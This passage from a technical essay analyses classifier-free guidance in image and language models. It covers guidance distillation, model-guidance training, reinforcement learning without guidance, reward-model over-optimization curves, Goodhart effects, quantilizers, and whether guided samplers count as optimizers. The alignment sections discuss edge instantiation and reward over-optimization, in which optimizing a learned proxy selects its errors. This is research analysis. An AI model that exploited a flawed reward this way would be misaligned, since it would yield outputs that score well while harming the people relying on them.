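where $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_u$ are the teacher's conditional and unconditional predictions. If these are 0.5 and 0.3 for some pixel, the student predicts 0.9. Guiding the student at γ′ = 2 gives 1.5, which is what the teacher would give at γ = 6. (This assumes that the student still predicts 0.3 when it gets no label.)

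*Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* instead distils the teacher at γ = 1 and adds guidance only when sampling. This keeps the usual meaning of γ, but guided samples again need a second prediction at each step. The paper takes this approach because the paths that samples take become more complicated, and so harder for a student to learn, as the weight rises.

Current open models use guidance distillation. Black Forest Labs describes FLUX.1 [dev] as guidance-distilled and FLUX.1 [schnell] as distilled both for guidance and for fewer steps. The guidance value of 3.5 in the FLUX.1 example code is therefore presumably an input to the network, not a multiplier on the difference between two predictions. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, this newer 32-billion-parameter model was also trained with guidance distillation to make it more efficient.

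Getting the unguided model back requires undoing the distillation. The user nyanko7 tried this for FLUX.1 [dev] in *Flux-dev-de-distill*, training a further student on the model's outputs at different guidance weights so that ordinary guidance would work again. In principle, the unguided prediction can be recovered from guided ones, because they lie on a straight line as the weight γ changes. If a student predicts 0.9 at γ = 3 and 1.3 at γ = 5, extending the line back gives an unguided prediction of 0.5 at γ = 1. With a real student, extending the line would also magnify any errors in the two predictions.

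### Model-guidance training

Tang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance*, put guidance into the original training, which makes a separate teacher unnecessary. Their method, model-guidance, changes the usual training target, the noise ε, to

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\right].$$

The two predictions in brackets come from a slowly updated copy of the network, and training treats them as fixed numbers. When an image's label has been dropped, the bracketed term is zero, so the network's unconditional prediction remains unguided.

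The brackets contain the network's own conditional prediction, which already includes earlier corrections, so the effect compounds. The result is therefore more strongly tilted than the distribution with γ = 1 + w that Tang and colleagues describe. For the same pixel, with correct predictions of 0.5 and 0.3 and w = 0.5, the target is at first 0.6 on average. Once the network predicts 0.6, the difference in brackets is 0.3 and the target becomes 0.65. The process settles at 0.7, which corresponds to γ = 2 rather than the 1.5 given by 1 + w. In general, it settles at γ = 1/(1 − w), and if w is 1 or more it never settles.

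They varied the strength for DiT-B/2, a small ImageNet model, with 400,000 training iterations. A setting of 1 means ordinary training here, so w is presumably the setting minus 1:

| Setting | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 39.2 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 1.25 | 9.86 | 176.1 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 7.24 | 189.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 1.75 | 8.21 | 197.2 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
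| 2 | 9.66 | 224.7 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

FID is best in the middle while the Inception Score keeps rising, the pattern Ho and Salimans found when they varied γ during sampling. However, recall did not fall. If the last row really has w = 1, an ideal network would drift further from the data as long as training continued. FID worsened only modestly, which suggests that either this network was far from ideal or the code used a smaller weight.

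For two larger models, Tang and colleagues compared plain sampling, ordinary guidance and model-guidance at 256 × 256 pixels:

| Model | Method | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | No guidance | 9.62 | 121.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Classifier-free guidance | 2.27 | 278.2 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Model-guidance | 2.03 | 292.1 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
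| SiT-XL/2 | No guidance | 8.61 | 131.7 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Classifier-free guidance | 2.06 | 277.5 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Model-guidance | 1.34 | 321.5 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Model-guidance gives better FID and recall than ordinary guidance, at about twice the speed. But its Inception Scores are well above the 236 that Sadat and colleagues measured for real photographs in the evaluation set. So the samples from these networks, too, seem skewed towards pictures that are easy to classify, even without guidance during sampling.

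The higher recall is harder to explain. If a network learned the guided prediction exactly, the same deterministic sampler would produce the same images as ordinary guidance at the corresponding weight. The higher recall must therefore come from a different effective weight or from the network's errors in learning the guided prediction. The table has only one guided result per model, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

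### Reinforcement learning without guidance

Image models can also learn to do without guidance from ratings of their own pictures. Zheng and colleagues start from the conditional predictions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with no guidance, and repeat the following steps:

1. Generate 24 pictures for each prompt and rate them with a reward.
2. Convert each rating into a number r between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is average for the prompt.
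3. Add noise to the pictures and minimize two squared errors, one weighted by r and the other by 1 − r. The first pulls the network's prediction towards the picture, and the second pushes it away.
4. Move the model that generates the pictures part of the way towards the newly trained one.

The second error is essential. When they trained only on the first, the rewards collapsed almost immediately.

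Let v be the network's prediction, $v_{\text{old}}$ the prediction of the model that generated the pictures, and $v_+$ the prediction of a model trained only on the well-rated ones. The minimum of the loss is then at

$$v = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,(v_+ - v_{\text{old}}),$$

where α is the average r of the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, and β is a setting. This is the guidance formula with "well rated" as the condition, the old model as the reference and 2α/β as the weight. At α = 0.5, the weight is 1 for β = 1 and 10 for β = 0.1, and Zheng and colleagues used both values of β. Frans and colleagues guided robots with a similar label, but they applied the guidance during sampling, whereas here the network learns the extrapolated prediction itself.

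The formula is also connected to the reward problem with a KL penalty. The difference $v_+ - v_{\text{old}}$ is proportional to the gradient of log α, so multiplying it by α gives a vector proportional to the gradient of α. Without noise, α is r, and the target is the old distribution multiplied by exp(2r/β), which is the exact solution for a reward of r and a penalty of β/2 per nat. At β = 1, one round of perfect training would multiply the probability of a picture with r = 1, relative to one with r = 0, by about 7.4. At higher noise levels, the target uses the exponential of the average reward instead of the average of the exponential, so it has the same mismatch between noise levels as ordinary guidance.

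Zheng and colleagues trained one model on five rewards, including the first three in this table, and kept the last three for testing:

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Legible writing | PickScore | Aesthetics | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 5.13 | −0.58 | 2.02 |
| Guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 5.36 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
| DiffusionNFT, no guidance | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 6.01 | 1.49 | 3.49 |

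Flow-GRPO, an earlier method, makes the sampler random so that each step has a computable probability, then raises the probability of steps that led to highly rated pictures. Zheng and colleagues report that it reached 0.95 on GenEval after more than 5,000 iterations with guidance. DiffusionNFT, trained only for GenEval, reached 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations without guidance.

Guidance is also optional for Flow-GRPO. The project's page, *flow grpo*, recommends omitting it from both training and testing to save time, and explains that reinforcement learning in effect distils guidance into the model. This can't be literal distillation when training uses no guidance, because the model has no guided teacher to copy. It learns only from ratings of its pictures.

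Whether it learns to do the same thing as guidance is less clear. Both methods greatly improve how well pictures follow their prompts, so their effects must overlap. But GenEval was one of the training rewards, so the score of 0.94 is weak evidence of anything more general. The gains on the three held-out measures are better evidence, though ImageReward isn't fully independent of the training because, like PickScore, it predicts which pictures people prefer.

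The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the choice of reward, which has no counterpart in guidance. Of the three Flow-GRPO models that Zheng and colleagues tested, the one with the highest PickScore got 0.54 on GenEval, less than the original model's 0.63 with guidance. Training for one kind of quality had apparently reduced another. All these measures rate pictures one at a time, so they can't show whether guidance and reinforcement learning leave out the same kinds of picture. A more direct test would compare the guidance term with the change that reinforcement learning makes to the network's predictions on the same noisy images.

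### Denoising losses with a sharper target

Guidance distillation, model-guidance and DiffusionNFT all train by adding noise to images and minimizing squared errors, much as an ordinary diffusion model does. But the ordinary loss leads to the data distribution because its targets are the noise that someone added to real data. When the targets contain a guidance term, the same kind of loss leads to something narrower. (MCLR, which adds a contrast between classes to the loss, also changes the optimum.)

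In the Gaussian example with a shared centre, guided DDIM at γ = 3 cut the variance from 1 to 0.25. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would have zero distillation loss on noisy versions of the real data, but its own samples, drawn with DDIM and no further guidance, would have only a quarter of the data's variance.

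## Whether a guided generator is an optimizer

The word "optimizer" can describe a distribution, a procedure or an agent. In the loosest sense, a distribution is an optimizer if it solves a maximization problem. A gas at a fixed temperature fits this definition because its molecules settle into the Boltzmann distribution, which solves the same kind of problem as the tilted distribution. Yet nothing in the gas compares alternatives. A procedure is an optimizer if it searches for high values, like a program that writes a thousand slogans and keeps the highest-rated one. An agent is an optimizer if it chooses actions for their consequences, like a chess program that picks moves for the positions they lead to.

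The distinction matters because the best-known danger of optimization comes from strong search, and a distribution can be the solution to a maximization problem without any search.

### Edge instantiation

That danger is edge instantiation, in which the cases that best satisfy a goal are extreme ones its author never intended. The Alignment Forum's article *edge instantiation* illustrates it with an exchange between two early writers on AI safety. Bill Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a universe filled with microscopic smiley faces would best satisfy such a goal, because more smiles fit when each one is smaller.

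Ambiguity alone doesn't explain this outcome, because if "smile" covers many things, picking one at random will usually give an ordinary smile. Maximizing some features of a solution, however, tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values, an observation the article attributes to Stuart Russell. Simple patches often fail for the same reason, since forbidding one extreme is likely to move the maximum to another.

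The article presents this as a hypothesis about advanced agents, but Russell's observation applies to any sufficiently strong search. Researchers have found small examples of it in ordinary generative models by searching for the models' most probable outputs.

### Maximizing a learned probability

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, did this for machine translation. A translation's probability can only fall as it gets longer, so their search could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. This let them find the most probable translation of each of 2,169 English sentences into German. They measured quality by BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises with a translation's overlap with a human one:

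| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens. Beam search gave good translations only because it usually failed to find the most probable one. In three other models, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences.

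Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, but the results clustered between 0.3 and 0.5 times its length, which is still far too short. The constraint moved the optimum to a neighbouring extreme, much as the Alignment Forum's article predicts. Dividing the log-probability by length fixed the lengths, but exact search still did slightly worse than ordinary beam search.

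A translation model can be only slightly wrong and still assign its highest probability to the empty translation. Suppose a sentence has 10,000 equally good translations that share 99.9% of the probability, and the empty translation has the other 0.1%. Plain sampling returns the empty translation once in a thousand tries on average, but exact search for the most probable output returns it every time, because each good translation is only about a tenth as probable.

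Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability density. Their sampler runs normally down to a chosen noise level, then keeps the random sampler's full score term but adds no fresh noise, which moves the image towards high density. This finds the exact peak only for Gaussian data, so the images are not proven to be maxima. On CIFAR-10, they compared these images with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher density.

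Dropping the noise early gave blank images, dropping it midway gave cartoon-like drawings, and dropping it late gave blurred pictures. The training data contained no cartoons. On a set of face photographs, blurring a picture always raised its estimated density, and stronger blurring raised it more. The estimated density also had a 97% correlation with how little information the picture contained, measured by compressed file size.

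These images could appear even if the networks learned the right density. Even for pure Gaussian noise, the densest image is a uniform grey square that sampling almost never produces. Density is a poor thing to maximize, and Karczewski and colleagues conclude that image generators should avoid regions of both very high and very low density.

Guidance has a different reward, log p(c|x). A blank image has high probability density, but nobody could infer the label "dog" from it, so guidance should steer away from blank images. If maximizing its reward produces bad images, they are more likely to look like caricatures of the label. These experiments therefore show what happens when a learned quantity is fully maximized, but not how far guidance goes in that direction.

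### From guidance to errors

Results from earlier sections supply most of an argument that guidance is a milder form of the same thing:

1. Plain sampling favours no outcome beyond its frequency in the data.
2. Guidance aims at a distribution that trades a learned reward against KL divergence from plain sampling.
3. Samplers reach that distribution or overshoot it.
4. The learned reward is least reliable where data are scarce.
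5. Stronger guidance therefore increasingly selects the reward's errors.

Plain sampling (γ = 1) does not reproduce the data either, because real models have errors. In translation, the *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) describes an evaluation in which plain sampling did worse than beam search. But the argument needs only the weaker premise that plain sampling produces each of a model's mistakes as often as the model's own probabilities imply. In the earlier four-token example, plain sampling almost never produces the meaningless "qzx", whereas a strong tilt without a cut-off nearly always does.

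Almost any distribution solves an optimization problem of this kind if the reward is chosen to fit it. The premise is informative only because log p(c|x) has an independent meaning and stays fixed while γ changes.

A diffusion model may also have no such reward, because the difference between two network outputs need not be the gradient of any function. This objection doesn't apply to language models, because the two probabilities for a text always have a ratio. For images, it means checking whether finished samples are easier to classify. In Ho and Salimans's ImageNet sweep, the Inception Score rose with every increase in γ, which is good evidence that they are.

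Overshooting doesn't always increase the reward. When classes don't overlap, guided samples crowd against the far edge of their class, even though the reward is the same everywhere in it. Because the reward is constant there, this overshoot can do damage but can't select for errors in the reward.

Contrastive decoding gives the clearest evidence for the scarce-data premise, because tokens to which the expert model assigns almost no probability, such as "NetMessage", can have the highest reward.

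For image guidance, the KL penalty gives some protection. Let h be the average of −log p(c|x) over samples from the unguided model. Since p(c|x) can't exceed one, the tilted distribution satisfies

$$\frac{p_\gamma(x|c)}{p(x|c)} = \frac{p(c|x)^{\gamma-1}}{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(\cdot|c)}\left[p(c|x')^{\gamma-1}\right]} \le e^{(\gamma-1)h}.$$

The numerator is at most one, and the average in the denominator is at least $e^{-(\gamma-1)h}$ by Jensen's inequality. The classifier's average uncertainty on real ImageNet photographs is 1.44 nats. If h has that value, no image becomes more than 1.2 times as common at γ = 1.1 or 18 times as common at γ = 3, so a flaw that appears in one unguided image in a million would stay rare at either weight. At γ = 15 the limit is about 570 million times, which is too large to be useful.

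The bound holds even if the classifier is badly wrong, as long as its probabilities never exceed one. Learned densities can break that condition, and contrastive decoding has no such bound even in theory.

Mild guidance often brings samples closer to the data, so raising the reward is not harmful in itself. The conclusion that it does harm still holds, but only for guidance weights above some threshold. Optimizing an imperfect reward that correlates with real quality should help at first and do harm later, and research on chatbots has measured this pattern in detail.

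### Guidance as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues resist the language of optimization altogether, using the equivalence described earlier to recast fine-tuning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and notes that it is also the standard justification for variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimizing a KL divergence.

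They give two arguments against the reinforcement learning view. First, maximizing a reward without a penalty puts all the probability on the outputs with the highest reward, and experiments in translation, summarization and other tasks found that this made outputs less fluent and varied. Second, a method that minimizes a different KL divergence works about as well as reward maximization with a penalty, even though it isn't equivalent to maximizing a reward. They infer that the good results come from minimizing a divergence, not from maximizing a reward.

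This collapse is separate from errors in the reward. Even if a reward captured people's preferences perfectly and had a single best output, one would not want a model that produced only that output. So a fall in variety at high guidance weights isn't evidence of a faulty reward, since even a perfect classifier would favour the most recognizable dogs.

The Bayesian view also separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it, and either step can fail without the other. Korbak and colleagues treat methods that steer a model during generation as ways of sampling from a posterior. Applied to image guidance, their distinction separates two problems that look like one to a user: at high γ, the tilted distribution may be a bad target, and the sampler may fail to sample from it accurately.

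The two descriptions lead to the same predictions because they describe the same distribution. Guidance is odd because it counts a single label as evidence more than once, and the Bayesian description makes this easier to see.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on AI alignment, accepts the Bayesian result but argues that in practice an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view also does not explain why the average reward in such training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

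### Over-optimization curves

A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of raising a reward model's output too far. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its output the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

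They then raised the proxy reward in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With either method, the gold reward first rose and then fell as the proxy reward continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fit the gold reward:

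$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where a and b are constants that differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to the start at e times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times the divergence.

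Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats. The curve then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training data made the later decline gentler. Using a larger language model hardly changed the location of the peak.

The gold reward can decline only if the proxy is badly wrong about some of the outputs it rates highest. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, some of the optimization would go into selecting outputs with favorable noise, but the gold reward would still rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is no longer true once answers are very long.

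The tails of the error are therefore decisive, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, prove in a more general setting. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.) A small example shows how suddenly this can happen to a tilted distribution. Suppose the quality of a model's outputs follows a standard Gaussian, and the learned reward equals the quality except for one output in a million. These exceptions have a reward of 10 and a quality of −5. Multiplying each probability by e^((γ−1)r) gives:

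| γ | Share of flawed outputs | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.013% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 51% | 5.88 | −1.85 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 9.88 | −4.89 |

Up to γ = 2, the reward looks trustworthy. Half a unit later, most outputs are flawed, and the average reward has jumped.

The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, and measured quality using another language model's judgments. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. This is relevant to guidance, which also has no reward model.

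Tilting can lead to over-optimization too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a new scaling law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It held for both best-of-n sampling and tilting the language model's distribution by the proxy reward.

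### Comparing the curves with guidance

The quality of guided images also rises and then falls as guidance gets stronger. In Jin, Xiao and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, ImageReward under ordinary guidance peaked at γ = 4 and then collapsed. In the ImageNet sweep, FID improved and then worsened while the Inception Score kept rising, much as the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward peaks.

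But these curves can have other causes. A loss of variety makes FID worse even if every picture is good and the reward is perfect, whereas the gold reward judges one answer at a time. ImageReward judges single pictures too, but its decline mostly disappeared when Jin, Xiao and colleagues turned the prediction instead of extending it. If errors in the reward had caused the decline, a sampler that still pushes hard towards the caption should have suffered from them as well. (Turning might also push less hard at the same nominal weight, so the evidence isn't conclusive.)

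A direct test would measure the implicit reward log p(c|x), people's ratings of how well the picture fits its caption, and the divergence from plain sampling, all on the same samples at each guidance weight. In a sampler that keeps its predictions within the normal range, over-optimization would show up as the implicit reward rising while people's ratings fall.

Divergence alone is not enough to compare guidance with other methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. They point out that a change unrelated to the reward can increase the divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold reward. Guidance makes such changes when it keeps pushing a sample that has already reached the target class.

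They also found that a KL penalty let the proxy reward rise further at a given divergence but did not improve the gold reward, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Writing guidance as a penalized problem therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe. The risk depends on how far guidance moves the distribution and how wrong the reward is on the outputs that become more likely.

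Gao and colleagues test only two ways of optimizing against a learned reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They leave others for future work, including GeDi-style steering, a method close to guidance that uses label-conditioned language models to push a text towards a label as it is written.

### Quantilizers and other limits

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit optimization directly. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q. The base might be the actions that a person would be likely to take. With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as in the base, so the expected harm that the utility function doesn't measure is at most ten times what it is under the base. No other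 strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

The guarantee works well against rare, large errors. In the example with one flawed output in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an average quality of about 2.66, and only one in ten thousand of its outputs is flawed. The tilted distribution's average quality is at most about 0.93 at any weight. Tilting multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the reward, so a single large error can dominate the distribution, whereas a quantilizer uses only the ranking of outputs by reward.

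When the reward has no large errors, tilting gains more reward than a quantilizer for the same divergence. In the beach example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 produces 20% people, 60% water and 20% sandcastles. Its divergence from the real beach pictures is 0.33 nats and its average reward is −1.39. The tilted distribution at γ = 2 has a divergence of 0.39 nats and an average reward of −1.07, but it more than quadruples the share of sandcastles, while the quantilizer only doubles it. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer produces only sandcastles.

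Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it can make an output at most n times as likely. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward still fell at large n. Such a limit helps only when errors are rare enough to stay rare after their probability is multiplied by that factor.

According to MIRI, Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the base distribution. Long texts have a problem similar to that of repeated games. The cut-off in contrastive decoding limits each choice to tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, but this does not usefully limit the whole text. If each chosen token became 2.5 times as likely as before, as with "Canberra" in the earlier example, a text of 256 tokens would become about 10¹⁰² times as likely.

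### Which kind of optimizer

The following table applies the three meanings to some particular cases:

| Case | Does the output solve a problem with a fixed reward? | Does the procedure search? | Does it choose for consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image guidance, γ = 1.1 | Roughly | No | No |
| Image guidance, γ = 15 | Generally not | No | No |
| Contrastive decoding with cut-off | Approximately, among allowed texts | Yes | No |
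| Contrastive decoding without cut-off | Approximately, among all texts | Yes | No |
| Exact search for a translation | Yes | Yes | No |

At γ = 1.1, the objective subtracts 10 units of reward for every nat of divergence. In the beach example, the tilted distribution raises the share of sandcastles only from 10% to 12%, at a divergence of 0.002 nats. In the ImageNet sweep, this weight gave the smaller model its best FID. Such a sampler is an optimizer in the loosest sense, but the term would be misleading if it suggested that the sampler searches for extremes.

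At γ = 15, fewer than one picture in a billion from the tilted distribution would show something other than a sandcastle. Real samplers can concentrate their output even more. In the Gaussian example with a shared centre, guided DDIM at γ = 15 produces the tilted distribution for a weight of 32,767. Its output is nearly as concentrated as a maximizer's, although a guided sampler's output is not in general the solution for any fixed reward.

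Guidance resembles a simple gradient search in that it adds something like a gradient at every step. But a guided sampler never compares two images or checks whether the reward has gone up, and more computation does not take it further. Ho and Salimans quadrupled the number of steps at γ = 5 and FID hardly changed. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiments, by contrast, a wider beam came closer to the maximum and gave worse translations.

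Contrastive decoding with beam search actually searches, and the cut-off restricts it to plausible texts. Without the cut-off, the search finds tokens that wrongly receive a high reward, and the text is unreadable. Of all these methods, contrastive decoding without the cut-off comes closest to edge instantiation, and the whole argument holds in this case.

None of the cases in the table involves an agent. Guided robot policies are closer to being agents, because in CFGRL the reward is the learned probability that an action will lead to the goal. But the policy doesn't consider alternative plans when it acts. It also learns that probability from recordings in which another policy made the later choices, which is why stronger guidance sent the robot down the worse route more often in the maze with two routes.
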